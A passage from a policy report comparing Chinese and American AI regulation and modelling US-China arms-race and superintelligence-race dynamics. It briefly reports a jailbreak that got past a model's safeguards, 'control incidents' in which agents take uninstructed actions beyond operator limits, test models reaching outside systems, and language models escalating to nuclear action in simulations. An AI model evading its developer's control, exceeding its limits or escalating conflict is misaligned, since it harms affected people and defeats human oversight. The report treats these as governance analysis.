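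The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. The company also needs two smaller sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether and has to give answers that officials will accept.

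A 90 per cent pass mark makes some sense for offensive language, where one bad answer does limited harm, but it would be a poor test for weapons knowledge, where a single correct answer about making a nerve agent could do serious harm. The 31 risks do not specifically include help with such weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2025, covers both the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control. However, it is only guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Seventeen Chinese AI companies also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

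The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A bank can give its staff an AI assistant without filing it with regulators, and a laboratory can experiment with its strongest model, although laws on data and networks still apply. The exemption suits a government that wants factories and hospitals to adopt AI quickly. It also leaves a gap, because a dangerous model can do damage before the public uses it.

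### Labels, fines and companion chatbots

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese providers have had to label what their models generate. The Hangzhou chatbot would need a visible notice on its text and images, and a hidden label in each file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when they find one. A user can ask for a file without the visible notice, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

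China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its new article on AI, the state promises to support research, training data and computing, and to improve ethics rules and risk monitoring. The article gives developers no specific new duties. The amendments matter more for their fines, which now reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for the most serious violations, including failure to stop banned content. A large developer could easily afford that, so the regulator's power to suspend or close a service is a much stronger threat.

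Authorities in both countries have written similar rules for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed requiring providers to interrupt anyone who chats for two hours without a break, and to have a person take over if a user speaks of suicide. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion services to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and to remind children every three hours to take a break.

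### The same chatbot in the United States

No federal law requires American developers to get a licence for a chatbot or test it before release. General laws against fraud and deceptive advertising still apply.

AI developers can volunteer for testing by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

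The center is poorly equipped for this work. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has also stopped publishing its test reports, so outsiders can't tell how thorough its recent tests have been.

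States have written most of the binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
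- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks without real human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The fine is up to $1 million per violation. California does not test the model or approve the developer's plan, so a developer with a weak plan can still comply with the law by publishing and following that plan.

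SB 53 can also miss a capable model that took little compute to train. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying a model's active parameters by its training tokens (pieces of text) and by six. DeepSeek V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, would have taken about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Chinese rules would cover that model once DeepSeek offered it to the Chinese public, regardless of its training compute.

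New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. California also requires large providers to put hidden marks in the images, audio and video their models generate, but not in text, which the Chinese rule covers.

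In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. He also threatened the broadband funding of states that have them, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back in its competition with China. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states. He was right that the order alone can't overturn state laws, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Its main effect is to threaten states with lawsuits and lost funds.

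### From voluntary testing to a forced shutdown

On 2 June 2026, Trump expanded the government's role in model testing with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

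Ten days later the Commerce Department required one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even an employee inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*.

The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to the statement, Anthropic had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government offered no public evidence against its account.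 The company had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, but this voluntary testing did not prevent the directive.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most probable basis for this power is a 2018 export control law, as applied to activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use them for AI models and access to those models.

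OpenAI also came under pressure that month, and on 26 June it confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. The government allowed more than 100 trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

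The agencies finished the voluntary scheme in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not even know which models it covered.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The left-leaning think tank has a good case, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a rival's product will find it hard to refuse a request for early access. The James Madison Institute worries that officials who can block a company's revenue can also demand other concessions, including over what a model may output. That would bring the American system closer to the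 Chinese one.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) agreed to a two-page safety accord. Under it, companies should have internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems. The accord creates no legal duty, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it morally binding.

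At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the AI accord agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The administration has not said how it will check that the companies meet these commitments. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who may be lenient to avoid losing the client.

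On 16 October, three federal agencies, including the NSA, also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their new term, "control incident", which means that an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The term excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent into those actions. If Congress made reporting compulsory, a shared definition would make incident reports easier to compare.

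### What the incoming Congress proposes

In early December the United States still had no general federal licence and no compulsory federal testing. Several bills would change that, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026):

- **The FRONTIER Act** would require developers to assess risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
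- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would make developers keep a working means of shutting their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, which Senator Mark Warner proposes, would create a federal process for testing and verifying models.
- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

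Of these bills, the FRONTIER Act has the best chance of passing because it has sponsors from both parties and resembles what companies already do under SB 53 and the accord. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company defying a suspension could face civil or criminal penalties, which the accord lacks.

The main dispute is over state law. The discussion draft behind the bill would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how developers build models, including the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame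 and colleagues, 2026).

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects this to be difficult, because Trump dislikes anything that could slow the industry. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A law limited to catastrophic risk looks possible in 2027, but a ban on superintelligence looks very unlikely.

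### The two systems side by side

The table compares the rules for a new general chatbot. California has its own column because its law does more than any federal statute to regulate frontier models.

| | China | US federal government | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Offering the chatbot to the public in China | Nothing in general, but officials can impose a licence on one company | Training a model with more than 10^26 calculations |
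| Who checks | The company or a tester it hires, then provincial and national officials | CAISSI and security agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer, though the state can sue |
| When | Before release | Before release, for up to 30 days | At release, and after any incident |
| Penalty | Fines up to 10 million yuan, suspension or closure | None for declining a test; export penalties for defying a licence order | Up to $1 million per violation |
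| Catastrophic risk | In voluntary guidance | Cyber risk in the June order, wider risks in the voluntary accord | Yes, with a legal definition |

The maximum fines in the two countries are close, and both are trivial for a company the size of Alibaba or Google. The important difference is that Chinese officials can block a chatbot's launch under published rules, whereas American officials have had to stretch an export law to do something similar.

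### Is China unregulated, or stricter?

China restricts public chatbots, contrary to Trump's claim that it has no AI restrictions comparable to American ones. A Chinese start-up must pass a government review before it releases a chatbot to the public, and must label what the chatbot writes. An American start-up can release the same product without a government review. If its model is small, California's SB 53 won't apply either.

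His claim is closer to the truth for catastrophic risk. No published Chinese rule matches SB 53's requirement to plan for a model that helps with a biological weapon or evades control. Chinese regulators have wide discretion, so they could still refuse to list a model they thought dangerous. But they are unlikely to find a danger that their standard tests do not cover.

Whether Chinese rules are stricter than American ones depends on the subject. They are much stricter about political speech and somewhat stricter about labelling AI-generated content. Much of that strictness protects the Communist Party from criticism and does not make models safer. China's approach to companion chatbots is close to California's.

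Chinese rules are weakest before release, when a developer is training a model or using it internally. Several of the worst American incidents of 2026 happened at this stage. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. The Interim Measures would not have required a Chinese laboratory in the same position to file anything, because it was not yet offering the model to the public. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to report on the catastrophic risks of internal use, but it did not prevent the American incidents and relies heavily on companies to notice and report their own failures.

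Open-weight models are hard for either country to control. Chinese regulators can close a chatbot, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and neither can an American suspension order.

### How far the rules reach armies and spies

China's civilian AI rules hardly apply to the PLA. The Interim Measures exempt AI that is not offered as a service to the public, such as a targeting program for an army unit. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law also leave military networks and data to the Central Military Commission. An arms company such as CETC can therefore build a model for the PLA without filing it with the Cyberspace Administration. The PLA does not publish any safety tests it applies in a comparable form.

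China's civilian rules may still affect the PLA indirectly. If the PLA uses DeepSeek's models for intelligence work, the models probably retain some of the training that makes them give approved political answers. An analyst asking about public opinion in Taiwan might get a misleading reply. The PLA could retrain an open-weight model to correct this if it noticed the problem.

American rules give security agencies part of the job of inspecting AI models. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models deserve special scrutiny and could get access to them before the public does. It may want to use some of these models in its own operations, but the order requires the voluntary scheme to include limits on how the government uses them.

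California's SB 53 applies to developers regardless of who their customers are, so a frontier model that the Pentagon buys may already be covered by a public safety plan. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and California has no authority over how a military unit uses the model. The June suspension order was aimed at foreigners, but the NSA reportedly also lost access to Mythos when Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

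## Models of arms races and what unequal strengths change

American and Chinese officials can each punish a company at home, but no authority above the two governments can enforce a bargain between them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic account of the security dilemma, starts from this lack of a higher authority. Each government has to protect itself, often in ways that make others less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

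How severe the dilemma becomes depends partly on what each side wants. Two simple games separate the main cases.

### When reassurance works

In both games the United States and China each decide whether to hold back or arm, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the other does not.

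| | China holds back | China arms |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In an arms race of this kind, each side's first choice is for both to hold back.

| | China holds back | China arms |
|---|---|---|
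| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by arming whether or not China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China arms. Washington would therefore still arm even if it were convinced that Beijing would hold back. An agreement that prevents both sides from cheating could help, and so could repetition, because a government that expects many more rounds has to worry about retaliation.

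In the stag hunt, each side arms only because it fears that the other will, so reassurance can work. If the rankings are treated as numerical payoffs, the United States should hold back once it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If being caught unarmed were far worse, say −5 instead of 1, it would need to be almost 90 per cent sure. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A country that could survive being exploited can wait to see what the other side does.

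Neither government can see how the other ranks the possible outcomes. A government that wanted to arm while the other held back would also talk about mutual restraint, and even a sincere one can't bind its successors.

### Richardson's equations

The games allow only one choice, between arming and holding back. Lewis Richardson, a British scientist, instead described how two countries' arms levels change over time. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives his equations, here with *a* and *b* in place of two Greek letters:

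dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- **x and y** are the two countries' arms levels, usually measured by spending.
- **dx/dt and dy/dt** are the rates at which those levels change.
- **k and l** measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms.
- **a and b** measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds each country back.
- **g and h** are grievances, which push a country to arm even against an unarmed rival. Negative values stand for goodwill.

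If country 2 adds one unit of arms, country 1 adds k/a units, the point at which the extra cost balances the extra fear. Country 2 responds to each of those with l/b units of its own, so its next increase is kl/(ab). Spending settles only if this number is below 1 (ab > kl), because each round is then smaller than the last. If it is above 1, each round is larger.

The algebra gives the same condition. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the resting point:

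x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

Any departure from this point grows or shrinks at rates λ that solve λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two solutions are real, sum to −(a + b) and have product ab − kl. Both are negative exactly when ab > kl, and departures then fade away.

The table shows three cases with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 10. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe the United States or China.

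| k | l | kl (ab is 0.25) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | Spending settles near 69 and 62 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Spending grows without limit |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | Spending settles near 85 and 54 |

In the last case, country 1 is as nervous as in the runaway case, but a calm country 2 is enough to restore stability. As a result, country 2 ends up well behind its rival, which few governments would find easy to defend at home.

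Grievances affect where spending settles, but they do not appear in the condition ab > kl, so two countries without grievances can still end up in a race if they react strongly enough to each other. Richardson suspected that people often mistake such defensive reactions for aggression.

Bad estimates of a rival's arms can have the same effect as fear. In the first case, if country 1 overestimated its rival's arms by half, its k of 0.4 would in effect be 0.6, and spending would settle near 157 and 114. If both countries made that mistake, kl would rise to 0.27 and spending would never settle. Published estimates of Chinese defence spending differ by more than half.

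Richardson tested his equations on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase grew with the total along an almost straight line, as the equations predict for a runaway race. The fit is impressive, but the evidence is thin because the line runs through only four points and Richardson assumed that the two alliances reacted identically. Jervis attributes the good fit to leaders' belief that wars would be short and the attacker would win, which made them react sharply to each other's budgets. With different beliefs, the reaction coefficients k and l would have been lower.

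The equations also assume that countries react at once. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) proves that slow reactions can destroy stability even when ab > kl. If the rates are yearly, the paper's formula implies that the first case in the table stays stable for delays of up to about 1.9 years. With a longer delay, each side keeps overshooting, and spending swings more and more widely.

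Weapons programmes often take longer than that, but the result is probably too pessimistic, because this version of the model also assumes that each country is slow to respond to the cost of its own arms. If each country responded to that cost immediately and only its reaction to the rival were delayed, ab > kl would guarantee stability however long the delay.

### Giving up safety to win

Teams racing to build a powerful technology first can make the technology itself dangerous by hurrying. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster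 for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is hostility. The team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose both teams know the leader is ahead by D, and let s be the leader's safety level. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which becomes its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than D/e. The leader prevents this by keeping its safety at D/e, or at 1 if D is larger than e.

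With a lead of 0.3 and full hostility, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. The runner-up would have to give up all its precautions to draw level. If hostility falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The runner-up could then draw level with a safety level of 0.3. Doubling the lead instead would raise the leader's safety level by the same amount.

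What the teams know also matters. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams, each with a capability anywhere from 0 to 1.5.

| What the teams know | Disaster risk, e = 1 | Disaster risk, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

In this model, a team that knows it is weak cuts back on safety to have any chance of winning, and two teams that know they are close do so to get ahead. The risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's strength, but American and Chinese developers can't avoid learning this, since they publish test scores and can try each other's released models. They know much less about models that a rival keeps for internal use.

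The model assumes that even the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* allows for luck and finds that rivals compete less when they discover a wide gap between them and harder when they discover a narrow one. Public knowledge of the rivals' strengths is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost settles the race. So far, leads in AI have been short because developers have repeatedly caught up with each other, which suggests that small leads are less decisive. Self-improving AI could change this by making a short lead last.

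A long lead may also be less reassuring than D/e implies. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But when rivals are very hostile, a wider gap makes disaster more likely.

### Being behind in different things

The United States leads in chips, frontier models and command software, while China leads in electricity, factories and drone parts. These differences can reduce direct competition. If the United States didn't see Chinese factory robots as a threat, and China felt the same about American chatbots, each would react weakly to the other's spending. With the reaction coefficients k and l both at 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, Richardson's equations settle at 50 for each country.

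Each side may instead watch the area where it is behind. Washington then buys drones because China can build so many, and Beijing pays for chips because America has so many. If these reactions are as strong as 0.6, spending grows without limit, even though the two governments buy different things. The equations depend only on how strongly each side reacts, so having strengths in different areas does not guarantee a balance.

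The Anglo-German naval race shows how catching up can alarm a rival. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that if Germany's fleet became superior, its army could conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Germany was trying to fix a weakness, but the British saw it adding a navy to an army they could not match.

The same could happen with AI. China could match American chips and command software, or the United States could learn to build drones on a Chinese scale, and each would still have its existing advantage, in factories for China and chips for the United States. Each government could honestly describe its programme as closing a gap, while the other could reasonably see it as a bid for superiority in everything.

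The lead in the safety model is just as hard to measure. If compute decides the race, the United States is far enough ahead to take precautions. If the quality of today's models decides it, the lead is a few months. The closest rival of a leading American developer is usually another American company, so domestic competition may put more pressure on safety than competition with China does. But a more hostile rival can exert the same pressure from further behind. By the formula D/e, a fully hostile rival 0.6 behind puts as much pressure on the leader as a half-hostile rival 0.3 behind.

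### Steady budgets and dangerous crises

A stable level of arms does not guarantee safety in a crisis. In Jervis's account, the development of an arms race depends largely on how much a country must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If defence is cheaper, each response can be smaller than the increase that prompted it, and spending levels off. The risk that a crisis turns into war depends more on whether the forces already in place give an advantage to the side that strikes first.

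In Europe in 1914, the incentive to attack first differed between navies and armies. Britain and Germany had competed fiercely in warships, but submarines, mines and coastal forts made a naval attack unattractive, so both navies prepared to defend. The armies, however, expected whoever moved first to gain a huge advantage, and their leaders were under great pressure not to wait.

Military spending can also be stable when a crisis would not be. The US and China could keep their AI budgets flat for ten years while each developed a cyberattack that could blind the other's command network. In a crisis over Taiwan, each would then have a strong reason to attack before losing its own network.

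AI could make crises harder to manage in other ways. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that Cold War leaders often had hours to decide and ways to talk to each other. Automated systems may leave much less time. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

Handing decisions to current kinds of AI may not help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites an experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models date from around 2023, but a later study of 12 newer models had similar results. Simulations have no real casualties, so they are weak evidence about how a government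 would use such advice.

Better AI could also add stability by helping to monitor agreements or correct a leader's misreading of a rival. A hotline can help too, by calming a crisis without changing either side's budget.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stabilise a race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. They argue that a country with sole control of it could dominate all its rivals and perhaps neutralise their nuclear weapons. In their view, no major power would wait for that to happen, so each would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

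Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or corrupting a model and, at worst, end with destroying data centres, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI. Governments would agree on escalation steps, discuss where the limits lie, accept inspections and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals panic.

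Under the proposal, the country with fewer chips would not have to match its rival if it could disable the rival's largest projects. But each side would need to be able to see what the other was doing and stop it, because if only one side could do both, it would be free to race.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals may not see a breakthrough coming. Fujimoto and Benz draw a comparison with a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't easily show whether it is running a self-improving AI or a chatbot for customers.

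Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They also say that spies already have good reason to watch AI laboratories, and that inspections and chip location checks could help. The first point is fair, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would work, since they require each government to know when to act. The inspections would need the kind of cooperation that the rivals now lack.

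**Thresholds.** *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, examines the conditions for such deterrence. One condition is that rivals can detect some stage of AI progress while there is still time to prevent superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might take only days or weeks, which would leave too little time.

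Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier limit. They also don't think a limit has to be exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas AI is taking over research gradually, and a government could find a reason at every step to wait a little longer.

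Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, warn that bad intelligence could lead a government to attack a rival's AI project too early. They also doubt that the threat of such an attack would deter anyone, since a country would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival destroy it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the key people on both sides already believe in it.

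Hendrycks and Khoja reply that escalating in small steps would let a government show its alarm before doing anything drastic. They also argue, more modestly, that even a country that was not deterred would have to divert money to protecting its project, which would slow it down.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the plan proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, differs from the nuclear deterrence the paper compares it to. Under nuclear deterrence, each side can retaliate after an attack, so neither gains much by going first. MAIM, as the paper describes it, relies on pre-emption. A government that thinks its rival is about to succeed has to act before it does, the same pressure that made 1914 so dangerous. The plan might therefore slow the race but make a crisis worse. Starting with small, reversible cyberattacks would reduce that danger, but only if the other side recognised them as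 limited.

### Three risks in racing for superintelligence

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) argues against racing altogether. A country that races could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of the AI it builds. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new and would threaten the winner as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent.

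Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either government would start a preventive war. Both have nuclear weapons, and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That disbelief would also leave them unprepared for an AI that escaped control. But if one country's AI were visibly improving itself, the other might accept a risk of nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis.

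The best-known argument for racing, made in 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that being ahead leaves time to work on safety. This matches the formula D/e, in which a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then use its lead for safety instead of getting further ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

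Their first objection is stronger because it does not depend on who is president. A longer lead makes careful work easier but gives a frightened rival more reason to attack, and a shorter lead does the reverse. While hostility stays high, no size of lead removes both the risk of careless work and the risk of attack, but lower hostility reduces both.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing for superintelligence yet, and they warn that constant American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They want Washington to improve AI safety at home and work on it with Beijing, so that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. Safety research would be easiest to share where it reveals little about how to build stronger models. Some safety research does reveal this, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful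 to an army.

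## Whether the two countries' behaviour fits a race

If the United States and China are in an AI race, we would expect each government to increase its effort when the other does, to want the same prize as the other, and to give up some caution to get it sooner. Rising budgets alone don't prove a race, because two countries can arm at the same time for separate reasons.

### How the Pentagon reacted to the Beijing parade

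The clearest case of one side reacting to the other is the American response to China's September 2025 parade, after which Anduril began making its Fury drone three months early. In *Mutually automated destruction*, a New York Times report by Frenkel and colleagues carried by The Indian Express, three unnamed defence and intelligence officials said the Pentagon had concluded that its programme lagged. Only one official linked the early start to China. Officials who want more money for drones have a reason to say that the United States is behind.

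The American programme began before the parade. The US Air Force flew an experimental drone of this kind in 2019 and picked Anduril to build test aircraft in 2024. The parade may therefore explain why production began in March instead of June, but not why the Pentagon wanted the drones.

The war in Ukraine better explains much of what the Pentagon has tried to buy since. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes billions for defences against drones, and its contests are for cheap attack drones, which have little in common with the aircraft in the parade. Ukraine held off a larger army with converted racing drones and remote-controlled boats. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, called that war "a laboratory for the world". Kempkey and colleagues judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by showing which weapons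 work and spreading them. The Iran war began only in late February 2026, probably too late to shape much of the budget request, which reached Congress in April.

The wars and the rivalry with China can both explain the Pentagon's demand for drones. The war in Ukraine showed it that cheap drones are useful, and a possible war over Taiwan gives it a reason to want hundreds of thousands of them.

Companies benefit from the rivalry too. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which sells AI weapons, says that Russia, China and the United States are all building them as a deterrent. Despite pressure from industry and alarm at the Pentagon, Congress has not provided most of the money requested for drones, so the American reaction to China is much larger in budget requests than in approved spending.

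### Is China reacting to American weapons?

There is little public evidence that American drones or AI weapons have caused China to start or speed up a particular programme. The PLA wants tools to track American submarines, which shows whom it expects to fight but doesn't alone show that any recent American move prompted the purchase. China's official defence budget grew by 7 per cent in 2026, with no sudden jump. The best data on PLA contracts end in 2024, before the Pentagon's very large drone request.

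China could easily react in secret. American intelligence officials say that Chinese, Russian and American operatives all watch one another's factories, military displays and weapons deals. Beijing therefore probably knows about Anduril's factory, and it can read the Pentagon's published budget.

In trade, Chinese officials describe their measures as a reaction. In October 2025, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian defended China's expanded export controls on rare earths. She said that Washington had introduced 20 measures against China in just over 20 days after talks in Madrid, according to Sinocism's *US “seriously distorts and exaggerates China’s measures”*. The ministry had an interest in blaming Washington, and officials probably needed more than three weeks to write such detailed controls. As with Anduril's factory, the rival's actions may explain the timing of the plan better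 than they explain the plan itself.

Chinese officials also say they fear American AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that systems like those of Anthropic and OpenAI could find software flaws at scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A day later China updated its AI safety framework, partly to reduce such risks. This defensive step should worry Washington less than a new cyber weapon would, although China would not announce such a weapon if it also built one.

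### The dispute over whether China is racing

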